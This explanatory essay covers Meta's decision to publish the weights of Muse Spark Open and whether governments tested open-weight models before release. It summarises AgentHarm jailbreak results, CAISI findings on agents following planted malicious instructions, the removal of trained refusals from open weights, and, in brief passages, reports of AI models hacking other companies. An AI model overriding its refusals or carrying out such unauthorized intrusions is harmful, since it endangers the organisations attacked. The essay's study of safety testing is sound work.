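Meta kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April, but Zuckerberg wrote on launch day that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta said in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), published the same day, that its safety standards applied to both open and closed models, but it gave no reason there for withholding the weights.

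The test results would have been a good reason to withhold Muse Spark's weights. Meta considered the model high-risk without safeguards, and some of those safeguards depended on Meta's own service. Meta had also left out tests in which an attacker retrains the model, because it assumed that users would not have the weights. Its report therefore could not justify publishing them. But safety may not have been the reason for the decision, since Meta also had commercial reasons to keep its best model to itself.

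Meta changed direction in August. On August 10, five days after disclosing the break-in, it released the small open model Muse Glimmer and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, as reported in Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Zuckerberg published an essay of more than 6,000 words the same day on the company's approach to AI and its governance. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) also described the release as part of a push for open access.

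Meta did not apply the new policy to every model. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 at the start of September and would not say whether it would open the weights. Constantin also points out that the EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover the most advanced ones. Publishing the weights of such a model would therefore not free Meta from the Act's requirements to evaluate it.

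### The evidence behind Muse Spark Open

Meta released the promised weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, about nine weeks after the announcement. The full evaluation report was still to come. Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and relied on its own finding that the model met the thresholds for release.

All of this evidence came from Meta. In its announcement of Muse Spark Open, Meta didn't name any outside tester, private or governmental, or report anything comparable to Apollo's work on the original Muse Spark. An outsider may have tested the model for severe risks before its release, but Meta is the only organisation known from the announcement to have done so.

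The thresholds came from the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, Meta's third such document in less than two years. The April rules may no longer have applied, including the rule that Meta must retrain a model in dangerous subjects before publishing its weights. Meta reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured", but it didn't say in its announcement whether those safeguards had survived attempts to train them away, which is the most important result for an open model.

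It is also unclear how the model met the thresholds. Meta had rated Muse Spark 1.1 high-risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards, and could not rule out the same rating for hacking. Muse Spark Open came from the next version, 1.2. Meta may have removed some of the dangerous knowledge, or found a way to make refusals hard to undo. It may also have concluded that the model added little to what other open models already offered, or judged it by different standards. These explanations have very different implications for safety, and Meta didn't say in its announcement which of them apply.

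An independent test could have helped here, and Meta's launch arrangements suggest that early access was practical. Seven companies, including Groq and Together AI, offered the model through their own services on the day of release, and Meta had worked to optimize it for Apple, AMD and Nvidia hardware. Hosting a model with 816 billion parameters takes preparation, so some of these partners probably had the weights or detailed technical information beforehand. If so, Meta was willing to share an unreleased model with outsiders for commercial reasons, and fear of leaks would be a weak excuse for not sharing it with a government institute.

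## Government tests of Llama after its release

After Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 on 23 July 2024, government institutes could test the model without the company's permission. They used it in at least two published studies that autumn. In one, three national institutes practised running the same tests on it together. In the other, the British institute worked with Gray Swan, the security company that later tested Muse Spark for Meta, to measure how readily Llama and other models carried out harmful tasks. Neither study measured how much Llama could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. The American institute has since run more thorough tests on Chinese open-weight models.

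### The joint exercise of November 2024

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024, with nine countries and the European Union as members. The same day, it announced the results of a joint test. The model tested was Llama 3.1 405B, the largest version, according to NIST's fact sheet for the meeting.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the tests in October and November, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the tests in detail. The Network called Llama "an open foundation model" and gave no other reason for choosing it. Openness was probably a sufficient reason, since each institute could run the same model without negotiating access or waiting for Meta.

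All three institutes gave Llama a set of school maths problems called GSM8K. Singapore first measured a score of 89.9%, while Britain measured 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code, read the model's answers together and traced the differences to how the software picked out the final answer and how much the model could write while reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

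The American, British and Singaporean teams also used SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the text, to see whether the model would make one up. This time the teams deliberately wrote different instructions. The American team had the model reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 73.3 with Britain's basic instructions and 77.5 with Singapore's, which were also basic but included four worked examples.

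A nine-point gap is harmless on a reading test, but in a test of a dangerous ability it could determine whether a model crosses a safety threshold. A tester who made little effort would underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the same model.

The American institute ran the last test alone, trying Llama in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages with less training material, such as Yoruba and Swahili. The worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

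The Network acknowledged that the exercise had little to do with danger. It was studying how to run tests jointly, not producing new safety results, and its members acknowledged that models had probably already come close to the maximum scores on the maths and reading tests. The results appeared almost four months after Meta released the model.

That same month, the American and British institutes published the results of their tests on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests covered biology and hacking, and the institutes could have run similar ones on Llama because they had its weights. They may have done so privately, but the joint exercise is not evidence that they did.

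The Network's later exercises dealt more directly with safety risks. In June 2025, it published *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, a report on a multilingual exercise. Its third exercise tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The United States is not listed as a participant in either exercise.

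### AgentHarm

The British institute's work with Gray Swan was more directly about misuse. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI agents would carry out openly malicious requests that take several steps. In one task, the user asks the agent to find someone on the dark web who makes fake passports and email them an order. The agent has to search, open a page and send the message, all with simulated tools.

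There were 110 basic tasks in 11 categories, including fraud, cybercrime, harassment and terrorism, and the team made 440 versions of them in all. Each model got a harm score for how much of the malicious work it completed. The team also counted refusals, and repeated the tests with a jailbreak, in this case a standard block of text placed around the request. These are some of the results on the public tasks:

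| Model | Refusals | Harm score | Refusals with jailbreak | Harm score with jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.9% | 3.1% | 33.3% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5% | 14.0% | 63.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 91.2% | 4.3% | 92.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% | 16.7% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% | 13.6% | 72.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% | 0.0% | 80.5% |

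The largest Llama looks like the safest model here. It refused about nine requests in ten, and the jailbreak made no difference to its harm score. (Elsewhere in the paper, its refusal rate without the jailbreak is 88.3%.)

But the Llama models were also bad at harmless versions of the same tasks, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport. On those they didn't refuse, they scored between 39% and 44%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82% and GPT-4o about 90%. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that the Llama models often failed to write tool commands in the required format, even with a special prompt to help them. Some of Llama's low harm scores therefore probably reflect trouble using these tools. Someone who set up the tools to suit Llama might have got more harmful work out of it.

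The refusals are also weak evidence about an open model, because the team attacked the models only through prompts and tool settings, not by retraining them. The team said the tasks were relatively easy and tested refusals more than dangerous abilities, so a high score would not have shown that a model could carry out a serious attack.

The team used Llama through DeepInfra, a company that hosts open models, so it needed nothing from Meta. It kept 132 tasks private so they would not leak into training data, and ran them only where the developers would not see them. The results on these tasks cover OpenAI and Anthropic models but not Llama, although an institute that has a model's weights can run it on its own machines without any outside company seeing the questions.

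The paper appeared in October 2024, less than three months after Llama 3.1. All the models in the table are now old, and the institutes have since published results for much stronger ones.

### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

Donald Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models. CAISI has done so several times since September 2025, once with the British institute. The results are the best public example of what a government can learn about an open-weight model without an agreement with its developer.

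| Model | Released | Results published | Dangerous abilities covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | January to August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Hacking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Hacking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | By April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Hacking |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Hacking, but only refusals in biology |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026, with weights due by 27 July | 23 July 2026 | Hacking |

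Only the Kimi K3 results came out before the weights were due.

CAISI compared the first three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were also 12 times as likely, on average, to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates". The government is not a neutral judge when it has that message to promote, so it helps that CAISI publishes scores for each benchmark and describes its methods.

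CAISI completed the second evaluation, of Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, about five weeks after the model's release. CAISI found that it was the most capable Chinese model when it came out. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 40% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows why a second set of tests is useful. DeepSeek's own results put the model level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used non-public questions. An institute could check Meta's own tests of Muse Spark Open in the same way.

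The American models CAISI lists for comparison in these evaluations come from OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2025, CAISI used OpenAI's gpt-oss as its American open-weight model, although Llama 4 had been available since April.

### What CAISI did with the weights of GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) has the clearest account of the method. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers rather than through Z.ai's service. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly, a sensible precaution after the maths exercise of 2024.

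ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2%. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI's findings gave the public new information, because Z.ai had published no results of its own on hacking benchmarks, safeguards or agent hijacking.

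GLM-5.2's refusals depended on how CAISI phrased the request. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak. It never refused in ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building real attacks but don't state a malicious purpose.

CAISI had the model's weights but tested no version with the trained refusals removed. It noted that people who run the model themselves can remove them, so it described its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model. For the hacking tests, it did switch off the separate filters around the American closed models, which outsiders can't normally do.

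The biology results are even more limited. CAISI measured whether GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. A model that gave long, confident and wrong instructions would do badly on this test while posing little danger, and could be much less dangerous than one that gave a few correct answers. The public report doesn't show how much GLM-5.2 would help someone trying to make a biological weapon, which is one of the main things governments set up these institutes to find out.

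### Kimi K3 and the week before the weights

Moonshot launched its next major model, Kimi K3, through a hosted service and planned to publish the weights within eleven days. The British and American institutes published their findings seven days after the launch, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 got through an average of 17 steps, while GLM-5.2 managed 11 and the best American models 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which Mythos had been the first model to do only about three months earlier. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The test network had no active defenders, so the results are little evidence of how Kimi K3 would perform against a well-protected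 one.

Kimi K3 did worse at building attacks from scratch. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

The institutes ran only some of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", and they based their estimate of the model's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They did not explain what about the setup limited them, but they presumably had to use a hosted service because the weights were not yet public. CAISI had spent a month on GLM-5.2 and run a much wider set of tests.

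This is the only case here in which the findings could still have changed the release of the weights. Moonshot published the weights after the test, according to TechInformed. Neither institute could have stopped Moonshot. NIST can issue testing guidelines but cannot make them binding, according to an article in Just Security.

### Muse Spark Open

No institute appears to have published a test of Muse Spark Open, whose weights Meta released on 15 October 2026. Seven weeks had passed by early December, longer than CAISI had needed for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K2 Thinking. Hardware is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Meta advertises that the model can run on Apple's Mac Studio desktop computers. NIST's list of recent items from CAISI includes one on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from August, but none on a Meta model. The reported pause in publishing reviews may be part of the reason, or CAISI may be giving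 priority to Chinese models.

An institute could still test Muse Spark Open with its refusals removed and publish the results. The results would help companies decide whether to use the model and help others prepare for its misuse, but they would not show whether any government had seen the model before 15 October.

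## Meta's argument about testing open weights, and the replies

Any government can download Muse Spark Open and test it without asking Meta, and Meta has presented this kind of openness as a safety measure for years. In March 2024 it made its case at length in a submission to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a branch of the US Commerce Department that was preparing a report on open weights. Meta (2024) argued that outside scrutiny makes open models safer, that testers learn more when they have the weights, and that safety institutes in different countries should avoid duplicating work.

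A person could accept one of these claims and reject the others. Together, they might suggest that governments can wait until the weights are released and leave the testing to one country, but Meta did not argue this in the submission.

### Scrutiny by many people

Meta's argument about outside scrutiny runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer of a closed model relies on its own experts to find flaws, so some flaws go unnoticed for a long time.
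2. Regulators, researchers and hobbyists can all examine an open model, and between them they find flaws sooner.
3. They report the flaws or fix them.
4. An open model therefore tends to be safer than a closed one.

In a public letter in July 2024, Zuckerberg called open source "necessary for a positive AI future" and wrote that it would help people use AI more safely, according to Fortune (2025).

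The premise of Meta's argument is overstated. Developers of closed models can invite outsiders to test them, and Google had already given the British institute early access to Gemini Ultra. But those developers choose whom to invite and how much to show them, while anyone can examine an open model.

Meta's examples show that outside scrutiny improves later models. Researchers found that they could trick BlenderBot 2, an early Meta chatbot, into remembering misinformation, and Meta made BlenderBot 3 more resistant to this. Developers using Llama 2 sent Meta dozens of bug reports and requests, which it used in developing the next generation. In both cases, people who already had the older model still had its flaws.

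Meta also compared models with open-source software, citing Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in 2014 in a widely used encryption program. Website operators installed the corrected program because they wanted the flaw gone, but someone who wants help building a weapon has no reason to replace a model that provides it. Heartbleed had also been in the public code for about two years before anyone reported it, so openness doesn't guarantee that people will find a flaw quickly. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) similarly argued that open-weight models share some benefits of open-source software but differ from it in important ways.

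Meta conceded much of this. It told the NTIA that the developer of an open model "can't issue patches (unlike for traditional software)" and that a skilled developer could remove a model's guardrails.

Meta answered that criminals who find a flaw in a closed model are unlikely to report it, so the developer has to find it alone. That is true, but criminals don't report flaws in open models either, and the developer of a closed model can at least watch for suspicious use of its service. Meta argued more convincingly that closed weights can leak or be stolen, and that only the developer would then know enough about the model to limit the harm. It concluded that all developers should assume bad actors might get their weights. That risk is a good reason to test closed models more thoroughly before release, but it doesn't justify testing open models less.

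Open models can also help people defend themselves. Scott (2026), writing in the Foreign Policy Journal, reports that after an OpenAI model hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company used a Chinese open-weight model to respond because closed models restricted security work. The open model would have been just as useful to Hugging Face if a government had tested it before its release.

### Whether an open model adds to the danger

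Meta's main answer to worries about misuse is that people should judge an open model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what already exists. In 2024 it gave the example of phishing emails, which criminals wrote long before language models existed. Defences such as a second login step work whether a person or a model wrote the email. Restricting a model that can write phishing emails would therefore achieve little.

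The NTIA adopted the marginal-risk standard in its report on open weights. Supporters of open models then asked the American institute to use it too. The AI Alliance, a group that Meta founded with IBM, did so in response to the institute's July 2024 draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. The group also objected that the draft expected developers to manage some risks for which nobody had established safety methods.

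The standard is sensible because a government gains little by delaying a model when an equally dangerous one is already available for download. Muse Spark Open might be such a case. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) calls it the strongest American open model by a wide margin but places it behind Chinese models released months earlier.

However, an overall ranking is a poor guide to particular dangers. A model could be average at programming and unusually good at chemistry, and Meta rated the original Muse Spark high-risk for chemical and biological threats before safeguards. Applying the marginal-risk standard therefore requires comparing an open model with existing ones on the dangerous tasks, before release if the result is to affect the decision. Meta can run the comparison itself, as it did for Muse Spark, but a government could add classified knowledge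 about weapons and would have no commercial interest in the launch.

Meta wanted to compare open models with closed ones as well as with older technology. But a closed model's developer keeps control of it after release, so an open model with the same abilities can still add to the danger. And if each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one could pass the comparison while the total risk grows a great deal.

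In 2024 Meta predicted that open models would match and exceed closed ones. If Meta was right, a comparable model will usually be available already. Withers was less sure, because rising costs and secrecy might mean open models take longer to catch up. In that case, a new open model that did catch up would add more risk than Meta's argument suggests.

### Government access to published weights

Meta came close to claiming that publication gives governments the access they need for testing. The reasoning has three steps:

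1. People can analyse a model more deeply and reliably with its weights than through a service.
2. Publication gives the weights to every government at once, without an agreement or a request.
3. Governments can therefore test an open model at least as thoroughly as a closed one.

In its submission, Meta called responsible open-sourcing "the best means by which to test or verify model weights". It added that testers especially need the weights when imitating hostile states, which are more likely than ordinary users to obtain them. The American institute later tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability in detail without the developer's help, which supports this part of Meta's argument.

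The obvious objection is that the test comes too late to prevent the release. Meta knew of no technical way to regain control of published weights that would stop a determined and capable opponent. It wrote that its approach therefore focused on assessing models before release and continued afterwards with help from the open-source community. Meta and its critics agreed that an open model needs testing before publication, but disagreed about whether a government should take part.

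Meta told the NTIA that a developer might first release a very advanced model to researchers, to allow time to understand and reduce the risks. It had done this with Audiobox, a model that generates sound and could help people impersonate someone's voice, by giving only a small group of researchers access to the model itself. Meta could have included the British or American institute in a similar group for Llama.

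A downloader also lacks some things that a developer can provide. Testers of Llama, at least, did not need to ask for a version without safeguards, because Meta published the weights from before the training that made the chat versions refuse requests. But they did not get Meta's training data, which Meta kept private partly because it might contain personal information, and they did not automatically get help from the engineers who built the model. Those engineers might have been able to tell whether Llama's trouble with the tools in the AgentHarm study came from the model or the setup.

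Meta and its allies have replied that government review before release would cause delays. Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable" and that delaying American releases by a month could put the country's leadership at risk. A 30-day review could use up about half of a two-month lead. But a review would delay a release only if it took longer than the other launch preparations. An institute could test the model while Meta runs its own safety tests and works with hosting companies.

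Supporters of open models also worry that officials will design their rules around closed ones. Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes the American institute's 2024 draft as focused on closed developers at big technology companies. In a 2024 comment for the Mercatus Center, a researcher complained that the draft treated open-source AI as "something of an inconvenient afterthought". Such rules could favour closed firms, which can more easily monitor their users and already employ large compliance teams. By contrast, the American review framework of August 2026 reportedly covers only closed models.

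The institutes also have too few staff to test every open model in depth. They would have to concentrate on the most capable ones, such as Muse Spark Open, and leave small models to other testers.

Cost is a weaker excuse for a company of Meta's size. Meta argued against compulsory red-teaming for every model, citing a price of $10,000 to $85,000 for a security test of this kind, which typically takes several weeks. In the same document, it cited estimates that training a leading model would soon cost more than $1 billion. A serious weapons test would cost more than $85,000, but still a tiny fraction of the cost of training. Time and qualified testers are much harder to find than money.

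### One round of tests

Meta has also argued that countries should avoid repeating each other's tests:

1. Safety institutes in different countries look for many of the same dangers.
2. Separate tests cost developers time and use up scarce expertise.
3. The institutes should therefore agree on common standards and share the work.
4. An American company should deal mainly with the American institute.

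Meta made most of this case in its submission to the NTIA, where it recommended a formal agreement between the US institute and its foreign counterparts to "avoid duplication of efforts". It also asked the US government to speed up the institute's work. Nick Clegg added the last part of the argument a month later, when he told Politico that Meta's principal relationship was with the US institute.

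Meta also wanted protection from foreign rules that would force American companies to transfer technology, "including mandatory government access to foundation model artifacts", which would cover weights. The concern is reasonable for countries that might pass an unreleased model to a local competitor, but it did not apply to the British institute, which was asking for voluntary access.

There are good reasons for more than one institute to test a model. In the joint exercise on Llama 3.1, three institutes found measurement problems by comparing their work, and a single team could have missed them. A country also has its own interest in what people do with published weights, because someone in Britain can download Llama as easily as someone in the United States.

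Two institutes can divide the work or test in the same weeks, as the British and American institutes did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That would address Meta's complaint about duplication without leaving all the testing to one government. Meta's preference for a single main tester would also be more convincing if the company had announced a testing agreement with the American institute.

In 2024, Meta also argued that it was too early to make particular tests compulsory because experts did not yet agree on how to measure the most serious risks. A bad compulsory test could keep developers using an outdated measure. But a voluntary test carries little of that danger, and testing unreleased models is one way for institutes to develop better measures.

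### The same flaw in two models

Suppose two companies each launch a model on 1 June. Both models can explain a difficult step in making a chemical weapon, and the same unusual phrasing gets past their refusals. One company keeps its weights private and the other publishes them. An institute finds the flaw either a month before the launch or a month after.

| | Found on 1 May | Found on 1 July |
|---|---|---|
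| Closed model | The company can repair the model or delay the launch, so the public need never use the flawed version. | The company can repair the model for every user, but people have had a month to exploit it. |
| Open model | The company can remove the dangerous knowledge, delay publication or keep the weights private. | The company can publish a corrected version and warn people, but anyone with the original can go on using it. |

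With the later test, the closed model's exposure lasts a month plus the time needed for a repair. After that, nobody new can get the instructions in the same way, though anyone who obtained them in June still has them. The open model's exposure has no definite end, so an early test is worth more when the company plans to publish the weights.

The open model is also harder to fix. A filter that blocks the unusual phrasing might be enough for the closed model, but the open model's developer would probably have to remove the knowledge from the model and have the institute check the result. A month might not be enough time for that, and the company would then have to choose between delaying the launch and releasing a model it knew was dangerous.

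The July test of the open model still has some value. The government could warn chemical suppliers to watch for certain orders, businesses could avoid the model, and the company could do better next time. A late test would be more useful if the danger were hacking, because software makers could fix the weaknesses the model had learned to exploit, which would make even the original copies less dangerous.

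Now suppose another open model with the same chemical knowledge had been available since March. Stopping the June release would then prevent much less harm, consistent with the marginal-risk argument. But the company would know this in May only if someone had tested both models.

The example also assumes that the institute finds the flaw. It might miss the phrasing in May and a hobbyist might discover it in July, in which case public scrutiny is useful even after a government test. If the institute does find the flaw, the launch could still be unsafe because the company might not act on the finding.

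### What changed between 2024 and 2026

When Zuckerberg wrote his July 2024 letter, Meta had already said it might keep some models closed. It told the NTIA in March that it was "not dogmatic" about openness and decided case by case. It also mentioned commercial reasons for closing a model, including the cost of training. According to Fortune, Zuckerberg said on a podcast that year that a major change in AI's capabilities might make it unsafe to open-source a model.

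In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it opened as it worked towards superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every field. He and Meta had already stated this condition, but his tone was less confident than in his 2024 letter, and many people took the statement as a retreat.

Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights, and did the same with Muse Wonder in October. Neither launch contradicted Meta's earlier position, since it had never promised to open every model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta did not say at launch whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights.

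Meta changed its mind about computing power as a measure of risk. In 2024 an American executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify models that might need extra oversight. Meta told the NTIA that computing power was "not a useful proxy for risk over time", because smaller models could become just as dangerous. Two years later Meta used the same threshold in its own safety framework, together with a test of what the model can do.

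Zuckerberg's argument changed more in his August 2026 essay. He still argued that open software is more secure because more people can find and fix its weaknesses, but he relied mainly on an argument about power, which had been a smaller part of the 2024 letter. If one company or government controls superintelligence, he wrote, everyone else will be worse off, so the safest course is to give it to as many people as possible. He considered it especially dangerous for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

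This argument appeals to people with no loyalty to Meta. Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that has worked to destroy Meta's business model, called the essay self-serving but agreed with its defence of open source. Meta has a commercial interest in the argument. Chan (2026) pointed out in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Meta has struggled to keep up with competitors whose models are closed.

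Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, rejected the essay's whole approach. He noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why anyone at Meta thought they could control something far more capable. Fortune (2026) reports that he wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development. His objection applies to closed models as much as to open ones.

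Zuckerberg also wrote that leading labs should give the government checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, instead of waiting until the model is finished. The government would then see models months before the public did. He proposed that labs send technical staff to help officials find and repair weaknesses in important computer systems. The call for early access was new for Meta, which in 2024 had presented regulators as one group among many that could examine a published model.

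*Manifesto Destiny* (Frazier, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, contrasts this flexible process with federal screening that could take up to a month. Frazier is sympathetic but doubts that Meta will follow through. Facebook once let users vote on some of its policies but later dropped the scheme, and he thinks its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions, has also fallen short of expectations.

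Checkpoints would give officials more time to prepare, especially for hacking threats. They are less useful for deciding whether to publish weights, because the finished model may be more capable and because testing a checkpoint from before safety training cannot establish whether the finished safeguards survive retraining. Zuckerberg mainly wanted to help the government protect its systems without delaying releases, and he did not propose that officials approve those releases. He accepted that American labs could take more time over new risks when they had a long enough lead.

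His approach to biological and chemical weapons suits open models particularly badly. He wrote that such attacks had been rare and that if harmful examples began to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". Meta could change its strategy for its next open model, but that would not affect the copies of the last one that people had already downloaded.

In August, Meta promised a second new check on releases. Its independent board would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This could make it harder for executives to ignore a bad result. But directors who review a report are not testing the model themselves, and they may depend on evidence from Meta's staff.

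When Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, it repeated the essay's emphasis on individual freedom, writing that people should be free to run advanced models wherever they want, "including at home". On safety, Meta relied on its own evaluation and framework, and did not mention the board or sharing checkpoints with the government. Muse Spark 1.2, on which the open model was based, already existed when Zuckerberg's essay appeared, so the proposal about checkpoints may have come too late for it. But Meta published the open weights nine weeks after the essay, which was probably enough time for a government institute to test the open version first.
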